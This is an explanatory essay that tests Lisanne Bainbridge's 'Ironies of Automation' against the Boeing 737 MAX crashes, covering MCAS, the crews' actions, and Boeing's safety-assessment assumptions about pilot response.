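# Bainbridge's ironies of automation and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes

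## The two crashes and the system behind them

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper about the people who stay in charge of a process after machines take over most of the work. She argued that automation often makes the operator's job harder, although designers expect it to make the job smaller and easier. The operator is left with the tasks designers could not automate, and must also step in when the automation fails. But operators who no longer control the process day by day lose the practice and awareness they need to step in. Bainbridge used "irony" to mean a result of automation that is the direct opposite of what people expected.

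Thirty-five years later, two nearly new airliners of the same type crashed within five months of each other. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, dived into the Java Sea eleven minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, another MAX 8, hit farmland near the village of Ejere six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 on board. The second crash led to a worldwide grounding of the MAX that lasted 20 months, according to the flight-tracking service Flightradar24. On both flights, a sensor on the left side of the nose gave a false reading to flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

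That sounds much like what Bainbridge described. Whether it matches her argument depends on how the aircraft works and what the crews did, so those details come first.

### Angle of attack, stall and trim

A wing produces lift by meeting the oncoming air at a slight angle, called the angle of attack (AOA). Increasing this angle increases lift up to a point. Beyond that point, the air stops following the wing's upper surface and lift drops, which is called a stall. Pilots recover by lowering the nose, but the plane loses height in the process.

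The 737 MAX measures AOA with two vanes, one on each side of the nose, which swing to line up with the airflow. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee on Lion Air 610, describes where the readings go. Each vane has two electrical pick-ups. One feeds a computer that operates the stick shaker, a motor with an off-centre weight that rattles the control column when the aircraft nears a stall. The other feeds a unit that calculates the airspeed and altitude shown on that side of the cockpit and passes the AOA to the flight control computer on the same side. If the vane on the captain's side is faulty, his column shakes, his airspeed and altitude stop matching the first officer's, and any software that relies on that vane acts on a false number, all at once.

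The two sides of the cockpit are separate by design, so that one can fail without affecting the other. Barshi, Degani and colleagues point out in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* that this leaves the crew to work out for themselves which side is correct. They must do this while the stick shaker is going, which normally stops within moments, once the pilot has corrected the condition that set it off.

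Two sets of surfaces on the tail control whether the nose points up or down. Pulling or pushing the column moves the elevators. These are hinged to the horizontal stabilizer, a much larger surface that pivots through about 17 degrees. Pilots use the stabilizer for trim, moving it until the aircraft holds the attitude they want with no force on the column. If the stabilizer is too far nose-down, the pilot has to pull continuously to fly level, and at extreme positions pulling may not be enough. A cockpit scale shows the stabilizer's position in units of one degree, where zero is full nose-down and four is neutral. The two aircraft that crashed were set at 6.6 and 5.6 units before take-off.

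A pair of thumb switches on each control wheel runs an electric motor that moves the stabilizer. Two large trim wheels, on either side of the pedestal between the pilots, connect to the stabilizer by cable. They spin whenever it moves, and a pilot can also crank them by hand. Two cutout switches sit behind the thrust levers. Moving either one to CUTOUT cuts power to the motor, so neither the automation nor the thumb switches can move the stabilizer, and the pilots can move it only by cranking the trim wheels.

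The cutout switches are central to the runaway stabilizer procedure, the checklist for a stabilizer that moves when it shouldn't. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report by the American accident investigators, lists the steps: hold the column firmly, disengage the autopilot and the automatic throttle if they are on, set the switches to CUTOUT, and trim by hand. These are memory items, which pilots must carry out without consulting the checklist.

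As another protection, earlier 737s had a switch under the cockpit floor that stopped the trim motor if the pilot pulled the column back while the motor was trimming nose-down. On the MAX, the switch still stopped nose-down trim commanded by the autopilot or the thumb switches, but not by MCAS.

### What MCAS did

The MAX is a reworked version of the previous 737, with larger and more efficient engines. Boeing found in testing that the new engines and their housings tended to pitch the nose further up when the angle of attack was already high. It made some aerodynamic changes and added MCAS, an extension of an existing 737 trim system, so that the aircraft would resist the pull towards a stall as certification rules required and 737 pilots expected. Boeing first designed MCAS for fairly high speeds, then extended it to low speeds as well in 2016.

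The original version, which Boeing has since changed, worked like this:

1. Three conditions had to hold. The autopilot was off, the flaps (the panels that extend from the wing for take-off and landing) were fully up, and the AOA was above a threshold that varied with speed.
2. MCAS then ran the trim motor nose-down. Barshi, Degani and colleagues, in *Models of Human-Automation Systems*, give the rate as 0.27 degrees a second. On the accident flights an activation that nobody interrupted lasted eight to ten seconds and moved the stabilizer by 2 to 2.5 units.
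3. In a real approach to a stall the nose would drop, the AOA would fall below a reset value, and MCAS would drive the stabilizer back to where it had started.
4. A pilot who pressed the thumb switches stopped or reversed the movement at once. This also reset the system after a delay of five seconds. If the AOA reading was still high at that point, MCAS went back to step 2.

The third step never happened on these flights, because the faulty vanes kept reading high whatever the nose did. Steps 2 and 4 therefore repeated, with the next push coming five seconds after each correction by the pilot. According to KNKT, the reset logic relied on the assumption that a pilot who used the thumb switches would trim all the way back to neutral. A pilot who trimmed only part of the way back began the next round from a worse position, and the software did not limit the number of rounds.

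The NTSB wrote in 2019 that MCAS responded to a high reading from either vane. KNKT explained more exactly that only one of the two flight control computers was in charge on a given flight. That computer read the vane on its own side, and MCAS never compared the two vanes. Control alternated between the left and right computers from flight to flight, starting with the left whenever the aircraft was powered up.

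The floor switch had to be removed because it stopped the motor whenever the pilot pulled back. MCAS was designed to push against a pilot who was pulling back towards a stall, so the switch would have disabled it exactly when it was supposed to work.

### The evening before

The aircraft that later flew as Lion Air 610 had shown faults since 26 October, when warning flags appeared in place of the speed and altitude on the captain's display. On 28 October, engineers at Denpasar, on Bali, replaced the left AOA sensor with a used part that a repair shop in Florida had overhauled the year before. The replacement read 21 degrees off, and the installation test did not detect the error.

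The aircraft left for Jakarta that evening. The captain's stick shaker started at liftoff and continued for the whole flight. The captain's and first officer's instruments showed different airspeeds and altitudes. Once the flaps were up, the automatic trim pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed back, but the automatic trim ran again, and after several rounds they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain turned off the trim motor by moving the cutout switches to CUTOUT. When he moved them back to normal, the problem returned almost immediately, so he turned the motor off again and left it off. By his account, the crew ran the checklists for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes and a runaway stabilizer. They flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand.

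This crew knew about the sensor change, and KNKT thought this may have helped them, according to FlightGlobal. According to press reports from March 2019, a third, off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat also helped them find the answer.

They landed at 22:56 local time. In the aircraft's log, they recorded the disagreeing speeds and altitudes and a warning light for the system that gives the column its artificial feel, but not the stick shaker or their use of the cutout switches. Engineers flushed part of the air-pressure system, cleaned an electrical connector, and released the aircraft at 02:30 after it passed their tests.

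### Lion Air 610

The next crew took off less than four hours later. The captain, who was flying, had about 6,000 flight hours, and the first officer had about 5,200. The times below are in universal time, as in KNKT's log. Jakarta is seven hours ahead, so it was early morning there.

The flight recorder shows that the 21-degree difference between the vanes was already present during the take-off run. At 23:20:35, as the nose wheel left the runway, the captain's stick shaker started. Within ten seconds the first officer reported that the airspeeds disagreed, and half a minute later he reported that the altitudes did too. The captain asked for the memory items for unreliable airspeed and got no response. At 23:21:52 the first officer asked air traffic control for somewhere to hold because of a "flight control problem". MCAS had not yet activated because the flaps were still out.

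The flaps came fully up at 23:22:33. The automatic trim ran for ten seconds and moved the stabilizer from 6.1 units to 3.8. The captain trimmed back and called for the flaps to be extended again, while the aircraft lost about 600 feet. MCAS could not act with the flaps out, and Barshi and colleagues argue that the flight could have landed safely if they had stayed out. But the flaps began to retract at 23:25:13, and nobody mentions it on the cockpit voice recording. They were up at 23:25:27, and MCAS started again.

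According to KNKT's log, MCAS then trimmed the nose down for a few seconds, the captain stopped it and trimmed back up, and some seconds later MCAS trimmed down again. This cycle occurred 21 times in a little over five minutes, and neither pilot used the cutout switches. Some of the captain's corrections lasted as long as nine seconds, and he kept the stabilizer at a workable setting throughout, mostly around 5 or 5.5 units. He did not mention what he was doing. Meanwhile, the first officer had trouble finding the checklist for unreliable airspeed, then read through it while answering a series of heading changes from the controller. At 23:28:18 the captain had a flight attendant fetch an engineer travelling as a passenger.

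At 23:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over. Six seconds later the first officer replied, "I have control", with the stabilizer at 5.4 units and the aircraft in trim. At 23:31:00 MCAS trimmed nose-down for eight seconds, moving the stabilizer to 3.4 units. The first officer trimmed nose-up for one second. MCAS activated again at 23:31:15 and 23:31:27, and each time his correction was too short to undo it. By then he was pulling on the column with a force of 82 pounds (37 kg). He told the captain that the aircraft was flying down. The captain, who was on the radio arranging a block of altitude, told him it was OK. After the next activation the stabilizer was at 0.3 units, almost the end of its travel, and the first officer was pulling with 93 pounds. The recording ends at 23:31:54, one minute after he took control. According to the log, he trimmed nose-up for a total of about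 ten seconds in that minute, while MCAS trimmed nose-down for about 24.

### Ethiopian Airlines 302

By March 2019 airlines had received a warning about repeated nose-down trim and a reminder of the runaway stabilizer procedure, neither of which was available to the first crew. The captain of the second flight was 29 and had about 8,100 flight hours, and the first officer was 25 and had 361. This account follows EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the final report of Ethiopia's accident investigators. Times are again in universal time, three hours behind Addis Ababa.

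The left vane failed about ten seconds after lift-off. At 05:38:44 its reading began to wander, then jumped to 74.5 degrees within three quarters of a second, while the right vane's reading never exceeded 15.3. The difference was 59 degrees, far larger than on the Lion Air aircraft. The left stick shaker came on and stayed on until near the end of the flight.

The captain tried twice to engage the autopilot without success. On the third try, at 05:39:23, it engaged and stayed on for 32 seconds, lowering the nose to reach a minimum speed that the aircraft had calculated from the false AOA reading. At 05:39:45 the captain called for the flaps to come up. The autopilot disengaged at 05:39:56 and the flaps were fully up at 05:40:00. MCAS, which required the autopilot to be off and the flaps up, activated immediately. Nine seconds later the stabilizer had moved from 4.6 units to 2.1, and the captain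 was pulling back on the control column with about 90 pounds of force.

The captain trimmed nose-up for only two seconds, which brought the stabilizer to 2.3 units. Five seconds after he let go, MCAS activated again. This time he held the thumb switches for nine seconds, which cut the activation short and reversed it, but only brought the stabilizer back to 2.3 units, half its value before the trouble started. The first officer twice suggested the cutout switches, and the captain agreed. The switches were most likely in the cutout position by 05:40:38, less than 40 seconds after the first activation. A third MCAS command followed at 05:40:43, but the stabilizer did not move.

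The switches worked, but they also froze the stabilizer where it was, so the pilots had to hold the nose up by pulling with 80 to 110 pounds of force for two and a half minutes. The nose rose when both pulled and sank when one let up. The engines were still close to take-off power, at about 94 per cent, and at 05:41:21 the overspeed warning sounded and did not stop. The captain asked whether the trim was working. The first officer said no, tried to trim manually, and reported at 05:41:56 that this was not working either. The trim wheel becomes harder to turn by hand as speed increases, because the air puts more load on the stabilizer.

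At 05:43:04 the captain said that the pitch was not enough and then "Put them up", and the voice recorder picked up a click that sounded like the cutout switches. A few seconds later the flight recorder registered two short nose-up inputs from the thumb switches. It can register these only when both cutout switches are in the normal position, so electric trim was back on. These were the last such inputs, and they were too short to make much difference. Five seconds later MCAS activated for the fourth time and moved the stabilizer from 2.3 units to 1. In three and a half seconds the nose went from just above the horizon to nearly 8 degrees below it. The pilots kept pulling (EAIB puts the peak force at 110 pounds in its summary and at 180 in its detailed narrative), but the dive steepened. The recorders stopped at about 05:43:44, with the plane at 500 knots and more than 40 degrees nose-down.

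How much the crew's handling contributed to this is disputed. The NTSB (2023) complained that the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to human performance.

### Is this what Bainbridge described?

The crashes broadly fit the pattern Bainbridge described. The automation responded wrongly in a situation its designers had not fully foreseen. In its safety assessment, Boeing had relied on the pilots to recognise such a failure and correct it at short notice.

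The crashes don't fit Bainbridge's description neatly. Her operator monitors an automatic process and takes over when it goes wrong, but the two captains were already flying by hand when MCAS activated, since it ran only with the autopilot off. The Lion Air crew was not supervising MCAS in any ordinary sense, because neither the flight manual nor their training had mentioned it. And on the evening before the first crash, another crew with the same manual landed the same aircraft safely, despite the same faulty vane. An argument that explains why human fallbacks fail should also address the crew that succeeded and the pilots whose difficulty began while they were flying by hand. Whether Bainbridge's argument does so depends on exactly what she claimed.

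## Bainbridge's argument of 1983

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is a five-page paper, including references, in *Automatica*, a control engineering journal. Bainbridge defines irony as the opposite of what people expected, and paradox as a "seemingly absurd though perhaps really well-founded statement".

Testing Bainbridge's claims requires distinguishing her paradoxes from her ironies. A paradox only has to be true despite how it sounds, but an irony also depends on what someone expected. To demonstrate an irony, one has to find out what the designers expected and show that the opposite happened. Her opening paradox comes from Bibby and colleagues, who pointed out in 1975 that even highly automated systems, such as power networks, need people to supervise, adjust and maintain them. Her opening irony is that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's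 contribution may be. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, use the word slightly differently, to mean a solution that makes a problem bigger, which leaves the expectation implicit.

Bainbridge describes designers who see the operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so try to eliminate him. She finds two ironies in this attitude. First, designers make mistakes too, and their mistakes can become a major source of operating problems. She gives no figures, and says that people who had collected some were reluctant to publish them because some kinds of error are reported more readily than others and people disagree about where an error came from. Second, a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves him the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate.

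### The steps of the argument

The rest of the argument runs roughly as follows. The numbering is not hers.

1. After automation the operator has two jobs: to watch that the automatic system is working, and to take over, or call someone more experienced, when it is not.
2. Taking over requires manual skill to steady the process, and knowledge to diagnose the fault.
3. Manual skill decays when people do not use it.
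4. People retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. They also build it only by using it and seeing what happens.
5. Quick decisions depend on a picture of what the process is doing now, which Bainbridge calls working storage. That picture takes time to form.
6. A take-over usually comes when something has already gone wrong, so the operator needs to be more skilled than average and less busy.
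7. Nobody can keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour.
8. A human monitor cannot check, as it happens, a machine that makes decisions faster and better than he does.
9. Automation therefore gives the operator a task "only possible for someone who is in on-line control", meaning someone who is already controlling the process from moment to moment.

Faded skill, stale knowledge and the lack of a current picture of the system each make an operator's take-over worse, and poor monitoring makes it late. Because each premise supports the argument separately, refuting one would leave most of the argument intact. But this also makes the argument rather easy to confirm, since almost any accident involving an operator and an automatic system will match at least one premise. A fair test has to examine each premise separately.

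The premises also differ in strength. Bainbridge uses "impossible" about watching for rare events and about checking a better decision-maker. Lost skill, forgotten knowledge and an incomplete picture are matters of degree, so they support the conclusion that a task is harder much better than the conclusion that it is "only possible for someone in on-line control". She seems to have known this, since she introduces the conclusion with "One might state these problems as a paradox" and allows for exceptions elsewhere in the paper. She accepts that an operator can shut a process down by hand if it can be left for several minutes while he works out what is happening, and that operators who deal with alarms all day get plenty of practice.

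If frequent trouble keeps operators in practice, reliable automation takes that practice away. Bainbridge calls it "perhaps the final irony" that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on operator training.

### Scope and evidence

Bainbridge was writing mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Her typical operator sits in a control room while the plant runs itself. She gives aircraft as an example of a process that nobody can simply shut down, because it has to stay in the air. For failures that develop within a few seconds, which she thought only an automatic response could handle, her example is a nuclear reactor "rather than an aircraft", though each push from MCAS was over within seconds.

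Bainbridge's doctoral research was on people controlling the electricity supply to steel-making furnaces, and she studied how they thought by analysing what they said as they worked. As she observed in *Analysis of verbal protocols from a process control task* (1974), most research on human control at the time dealt with pilots and drivers, whose performance depends heavily on how fast they can move. Slow industrial processes had received less attention. Her ideas about operators therefore come from work in which thinking matters more than quick movement, while the pilots in the two crashes had to think and move quickly at the same time.

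The 1983 paper reports no experiment of her own and discusses no particular accident. The support for each premise varies a good deal:

- **Manual skill.** She cites studies comparing experienced and inexperienced operators as they moved a process to a new level. The experienced ones made few adjustments and got there smoothly, while the inexperienced ones swung back and forth around the target. This shows what skill is worth. For the claim that it decays without use, she cites nothing.
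- **Knowledge.** She asks readers to think of a school subject in which they once passed an examination and which they have not thought about since.
- **The current picture.** She cites her own earlier work, and mentions that operators of manual plants may come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing.
- **Watching.** She cites the vigilance studies that Norman Mackworth published in 1950, which tested how long people can stay alert for signals that rarely come.
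- **Checking a better decision-maker.** This is pure reasoning. If designers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person and take more into account, so the person has no way to keep up.

She also discusses morale, though her conclusion doesn't depend on it. Watching a machine is boring but carries heavy responsibility, and it gives people no chance to acquire the skills that responsibility requires. Her evidence is an automated plant she knew of, where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

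The premises may still be right, and several sound like common sense. But Bainbridge argues mostly from general psychology and experience of industrial plants. She does not indicate how fast skill fades or how much worse a late take-over is, and both matter a lot for the pilots of the 737 MAX.

### Where the ideas came from

Several of Bainbridge's concerns had already appeared in a NASA report on airline cockpits, Wiener and Curry's *Flight-Deck Automation* (1980). Wiener and Curry doubted that automation could eliminate human error, and wondered whether cockpits were already too automated. One of their cases is an irony as Bainbridge used the term. Some twin-propeller aircraft have a device that senses a loss of engine power after take-off and automatically turns that engine's propeller blades edge-on to the air. It is meant to stop a hurried pilot from shutting down the wrong engine. On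 a Nord 262 that had just left Los Angeles, a broken hose set off the device on an engine that was working normally. The crew then shut down the other engine, and people died when the aircraft ditched in the Pacific.

Wiener and Curry were more cautious than Bainbridge about loss of skill. People who trained pilots had noticed it in those who used automatic equipment a great deal, but Wiener and Curry knew of no accident or incident in which anyone had cited it as a factor. They thought some loss was probable, and listed how quickly it happens as an open question. They also asked whether someone who has been monitoring needs time to "warm up" before taking control. Three years later, Bainbridge assumed that this time was needed.

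Bainbridge and her commentators also disagree about the influence of Jens Rasmussen, who studied plant operators at a Danish research laboratory and divided behaviour into three levels: practised skill, following rules, and reasoning from knowledge of the system. In a 2017 tribute, also called *Ironies of Automation*, the former NTSB accident investigator Barry Strauch describes Rasmussen as perhaps the most important influence on Bainbridge. She has firmly rejected this. She traces her ideas to the research group she joined at Oxford in 1962 and to her 1972 doctoral thesis, and says she was well known for finding Rasmussen's models inadequate. The 1983 paper supports her account, since she brings in his three levels only when discussing display design, well after she has set out her premises.

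The disagreement bears on what Bainbridge meant by working storage. She complained that Rasmussen's models left out how people build up an overview of a changing situation. Her *Processes underlying human performance*, a long review from the 1990s, describes this as a cycle in which working on the task builds up the overview, the overview determines what the person does next, and the result updates the overview. If she is right, someone who takes over from a machine can't get this overview just by looking at a good display, because part of it comes from having done the work.

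### Later assessments

According to Strauch, Google Scholar listed 1,800 works citing Bainbridge's paper by November 2016, compared with 564 citing Wiener and Curry's. At least two of the works citing Bainbridge assess how well her points had held up.

In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) examined case studies from aviation, financial trading and cloud computing. They found that technology had become faster and more reliable, but that the ironies remained and new ones had appeared. For example, cloud computing is cheap enough for developers to bypass their company's procedures when they set up a system, which can make the system less dependable. Because they relied on published or reported cases, they could not say how widespread these problems were.

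Strauch compared the paper with accidents from the following three decades, several of which he had helped investigate. He thought much had improved. In 1983, two or three major air transport accidents a year were not uncommon in the United States. When he wrote, the country's most recent fatal commercial jet crash had been in 2013. He credited better equipment, training and oversight, including systems that warn pilots of high ground and bad weather. But he considered the ironies unresolved and doubted that anyone would resolve them soon. Designers cannot promise a system without faults, so someone must still deal with the faults, in the position Bainbridge described.

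He added ironies of his own, one of which is that automation can hide a pilot's existing weaknesses. The captain of a turboprop that crashed near Columbus, Ohio, in 1994 had failed two flight examinations before passing each on the second attempt. He usually let the autopilot fly his instrument approaches, which it did well, but on that aircraft the pilot still had to control the speed. In cloud and snow, he let the speed fall too low, and the aircraft stalled.

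The drop in accidents doesn't contradict Bainbridge's claim that automation can make the operator's remaining task harder, because accidents can still fall overall if automation prevents more of them than it causes. The bigger problem is how both reviews chose their evidence. Baxter and colleagues looked for cases where the ironies persisted, and Strauch looked for accidents that matched Bainbridge's descriptions. Neither tried to count the times an operator noticed a failure and dealt with it, as the Lion Air crew did on the evening before the first crash. The reviews provide good evidence that the ironies still occur, but they don't measure how often.

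### Disuse and leftover tasks

Strauch's examples also show how easily two separate claims in Bainbridge's paper run together.

Bainbridge's first claim, the *disuse thesis*, is that automation erodes an ability people once had because they stop using it. She writes that a formerly experienced operator who has been monitoring a process "may now be an inexperienced one". Her second claim, the *leftover-task thesis*, is that designers leave people with a task that nobody has checked they can do. She writes that the operator may be left with "an arbitrary collection of tasks", and that designers may have given little thought to supporting him.

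The decline of manual skill and knowledge belongs to the disuse thesis. Watching for rare events and checking a faster decision-maker belong to the leftover-task thesis, because a person in perfect practice can't do them either. The missing picture of the current situation also fits better under the leftover-task thesis, since even a highly skilled operator lacks it if he hasn't been controlling the process for the last half hour.

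Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of her time were "riding on" the skills of monitors who had once run them by hand, skills that later generations of operators would not have. Those later operators would never have learned the skills, though their situation is easy to mistake for skill loss. The concern supports the leftover-task thesis because they would face a task for which nobody had prepared them.

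The two theses need different evidence and different remedies. If people fail because their skills have lapsed from disuse, those who practise should do better than those who don't, and more practice should help. If they fail because of the task itself, even competent people in good practice will fail, and more of their ordinary work won't help. In that case, someone has to change the task, or at least tell them about it and train them for it.

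Strauch tends to merge the two. In his summary, the skills an operator needs in an emergency are likely to be for tasks that the automation has been doing instead. That is true of steering a ship or holding an airspeed, but not of tasks that no machine was doing, such as working out what has gone wrong with the automation.

One of Strauch's cases is the cruise ship *Crown Princess*. The captain and staff captain had entered the wrong sea conditions into the automatic navigation system and raised its limit on turning. They then left the bridge to the second mate, who didn't know about these settings. When the ship began to turn in ways he couldn't explain, he took over the steering and made the swings worse, until the ship heeled 24 degrees and 298 people were hurt. Bainbridge had predicted this kind of oscillation from operators whose skill had faded. Strauch quotes the passage but gives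 no evidence that the mate had ever steered better. As Strauch describes it, the mate had difficulty because he took over without knowing how the system had been set.

The 2013 crash of a Boeing 777 at San Francisco, which Strauch discusses as an example of degraded skill, gives some support to both theses. The airline discouraged its pilots from flying by hand, so they may well have been out of practice. But the automatic throttle had also stopped controlling the airspeed after a pilot reduced thrust manually. Boeing had not told its customers this could happen, and neither the pilots nor the airline's instructors knew about it.

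The crew of Lion Air 610 were in a similar position, since nobody had told them that MCAS existed. They had no skill in handling it to lose, and a pilot who flew by hand every day would have known no more about it. The crashes could therefore support the leftover-task thesis without supporting the disuse thesis. Supporting the disuse thesis would require evidence that these pilots flew or trimmed the aircraft worse than they once could, or worse than pilots with more recent practice would have.

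## The task left to the pilots

According to the leftover-task thesis, designers leave people with a task that nobody has checked they can do. The thesis is usually hard to test because designers seldom write down what they expect of the operator. Boeing had to write down its expectations because a manufacturer must show the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) what would happen if a new system failed.

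### How Boeing rated the failure

Manufacturers do much of this through a functional hazard assessment. Engineers list the ways a function could fail, work out what each failure would do to the aircraft and its crew, and rate it as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The rating determines how reliable the equipment must be and what procedures and training the crew needs.

Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS wrongly pushed the nose down as far as one activation allowed. It rated this failure "major" within the normal flight envelope, the range of speeds and manoeuvres in which the aircraft usually flies. A major failure is supposed to be rare, and it may reduce control, remove a backup or add to the crew's work.

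Boeing explained the rating to the NTSB in 2019. It said pilots would readily notice the stabilizer moving because the trim wheel would turn, the flight path would change or the column would become heavier. According to Boeing, they could return to level flight with the column alone or with trim, and if the movement continued, they would recognise a runaway stabilizer and follow the checklist.

Boeing rated the failure moderate because it expected the pilots to deal with it. A moderate failure requires less protection in the design, so the pilots become the main protection. If they respond more slowly than expected, the rating is wrong, and so are the design decisions that relied on it.

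The FAA asked specialists from NASA and the aviation authorities of ten countries and regions to examine the plane's certification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that Boeing had departed from its own instructions for safe design. Those instructions required engineers to try to remove a hazard, or protect against it in the design, before relying on the pilot.

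The team also questioned some of Boeing's arithmetic. Boeing rated one MCAS failure "hazardous" in certain parts of the flight envelope, which required a probability of no more than one in ten million. To meet that limit, Boeing multiplied the probability of the failure by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in those parts of the envelope, so the failure itself could be as likely as one in ten thousand. The team thought the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing test flights, and that using it this way was not standard practice.

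### The four assumptions

Boeing told the NTSB that it used these assumptions, among others, when it assessed flight controls on all its models:

1. Pilots will readily recognise a movement they did not command, and can counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a specific procedure.
2. Countering the failure will not take exceptional skill or strength.
3. The pilot will act immediately to reduce heavy control forces, by re-trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
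4. The crew will follow the memory procedures they were trained in to end the failure or limit its effects.

The first and last assumptions seem to conflict, since one is that pilots need no specific procedure and the other is that they will follow one. They probably describe two stages, in which the pilot first steadies the aircraft with the controls and then carries out the checklist that stops the problem.

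The two crews departed from the assumptions at different points. Both captains countered the first push, as the first assumption predicts. The second assumption looks doubtful for Ethiopian 302, given how hard the pilots had to pull. The Lion Air captain trimmed back after each push about twenty times, as the third assumption predicts, but he never cut power to the trim motor, which is the fourth. The Ethiopian crew did cut the power, but they had not finished trimming back and the stabilizer was still far out of place.

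The Ethiopian crew's mistake is easy to understand from the checklist, which does not tell the pilot to use the thumb switches before the cutout switches. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing, in its assumptions and tests, treated the thumb switches as the main way to stop a runaway. A crew could therefore carry out the memory items in order and still end up with a badly placed stabilizer that was very hard to move by hand.

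### What the simulator tests left out

Boeing tested pilots' responses in an engineering simulator. It moved the simulated stabilizer at the rate and for the length of time that MCAS would have, so the trim wheel turned, the column grew heavier and the nose went down.

The tests did not include a faulty AOA sensor. According to the NTSB, Boeing wanted to study the response to an MCAS activation regardless of its cause, so its engineers did not simulate specific causes. As a result, the stick shaker did not activate and no airspeed or altitude disagreement warnings appeared. On all three real flights, a false AOA reading triggered both MCAS and those alerts. The simulator pilots faced one problem with clear signs of what it was, while the airline pilots had to identify it among several others.

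Boeing's reasoning is understandable, since one test is enough to assess the mechanical effect of an activation if the stabilizer responds the same way whatever starts it. But the rating also depended on how quickly a person would recognise the problem, which varies greatly with the cause. The NTSB concluded that the assessment had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect the pilots' response.

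The Joint Authorities team found several other points at which the real task dropped out of the analysis:

- A separate analysis of AOA failures covered only the worst combination, with no reading on one side and a false reading on the other. Boeing already considered that catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. Nobody analysed a single false reading, which is what occurred on both flights.
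- Boeing concluded that several false activations were no worse than one, because the pilot would trim fully back after each.
- Nobody marked MCAS as needing extra study of how pilots would interact with it, so nobody designed tests for that purpose.
- In a Boeing engineering simulator that the team tried, turning the trim wheel by hand took none of the force it would take in the aircraft.

The second point matters most for Lion Air 610, because the first officer lost control through a series of incomplete corrections.

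Accounts differ on what Boeing did after it extended MCAS to low speeds in 2016. According to the NTSB, pilots evaluated the change in a simulator and Boeing found no reason to alter the rating. The Joint Authorities team found no documented safety analysis of the later versions of the software, and Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* also reports that Boeing failed to repeat its safety assessments. Both accounts could be true if the simulator evaluation did not lead to a revised safety analysis.

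Boeing thought about the pilots, wrote down what it expected of them and ran tests, but the task it tested was easier than the one it left to airline crews. This mistake is less obvious than the neglect of the operator that Bainbridge described, and perhaps harder to catch, because the assessment includes a test that the pilots passed.

### Four seconds or ten

Much of the argument about the pilots concerns how quickly they should have reacted. FAA guidance for test flights often allows one second for a pilot to recognise a malfunction and three more to begin responding. Test pilots deliberately wait that long before acting. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, manufacturers seem to have turned this instruction for test pilots into a prediction that airline pilots would respond correctly within four seconds.

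The effect on MCAS is simple to calculate from its rate of 0.27 degrees, or cockpit units, a second.

| Time before the pilot stops the movement | Stabilizer movement |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 0.8 degrees |
| 4 seconds | 1.1 degrees |
| 10 seconds | 2.7 degrees |

The four-second figure is the "little over 1 degree" that Boeing's assessment treated as manageable. The ten-second figure assumes that the motor runs at a constant rate. The first recorded movements were slightly smaller, at 2.3 units on Lion Air 610 and 2.5 on Ethiopian 302. If the Ethiopian captain had stopped the movement after four seconds, the stabilizer would have been at about 3.5 units instead of 2.1.

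Another certification test, meant to show that pilots could handle an out-of-trim aircraft, used an even smaller movement. Boeing tested the aircraft with its trim 0.6 units too far nose-down, which is three seconds of movement at the thumb switches' rate of 0.2 degrees a second. Three seconds at the MCAS rate would have produced about a third more movement.

The team found no studies supporting the one-second and three-second allowances. The three-second figure comes from guidance such as a 1968 document on autopilots, written when crews watched the autopilot constantly. The team doubted that pilots still watch so closely now that automation is more reliable. This is close to Bainbridge's point that people stop monitoring a machine that works well, although the captains in the two crashes were flying by hand.

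The team cites a NASA study as evidence that the allowances were too short. Working airline pilots in the study took substantially longer to deal with abnormal events, even ones they expected. Unlike an airline pilot on an ordinary flight, a test pilot knows in advance which malfunction is coming and what to do about it.

In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took "more than ten seconds to respond" to an uncommanded MCAS activation in a simulator and found the condition "catastrophic", which is also the name of the most severe hazard rating. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure described the test in the committee's September 2020 report on the MAX, in a passage quoted by AirInsight. Boeing recorded the result in six internal reports over several years, according to CBS News. Boeing had no duty to tell the FAA or its customers, but the committee's staff called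 its silence "inconceivable and inexcusable", as Business Jet Traveler reported.

The test is damaging but limited evidence. It involved one pilot and took place when MCAS was still meant only for fairly high speeds, so it does not show how long pilots would take at normal climb speeds. Accounts of the result also vary in wording. CBS News and Business Jet Traveler say the pilot took ten seconds "to diagnose and respond", which may mean that he was already holding the nose up while he worked out the cause. Aviation Week reports that Boeing eventually decided pilots could react in four seconds or less.

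According to the flight recorders, MCAS's first activation ran for nine or ten seconds before anyone trimmed against it, both on the evening before the first crash and on the two accident flights. The Ethiopian captain began trimming about three seconds after the movement ended, or roughly twelve seconds after it started. All three crews, including the one that landed safely, therefore took longer than the four seconds assumed for trimming. They may have pulled on the column sooner, so these times do not show when they first noticed something was wrong. But the delays suggest that the four-second assumption was unrealistic for this failure, and that the difficulty was not limited to the pilots who died.

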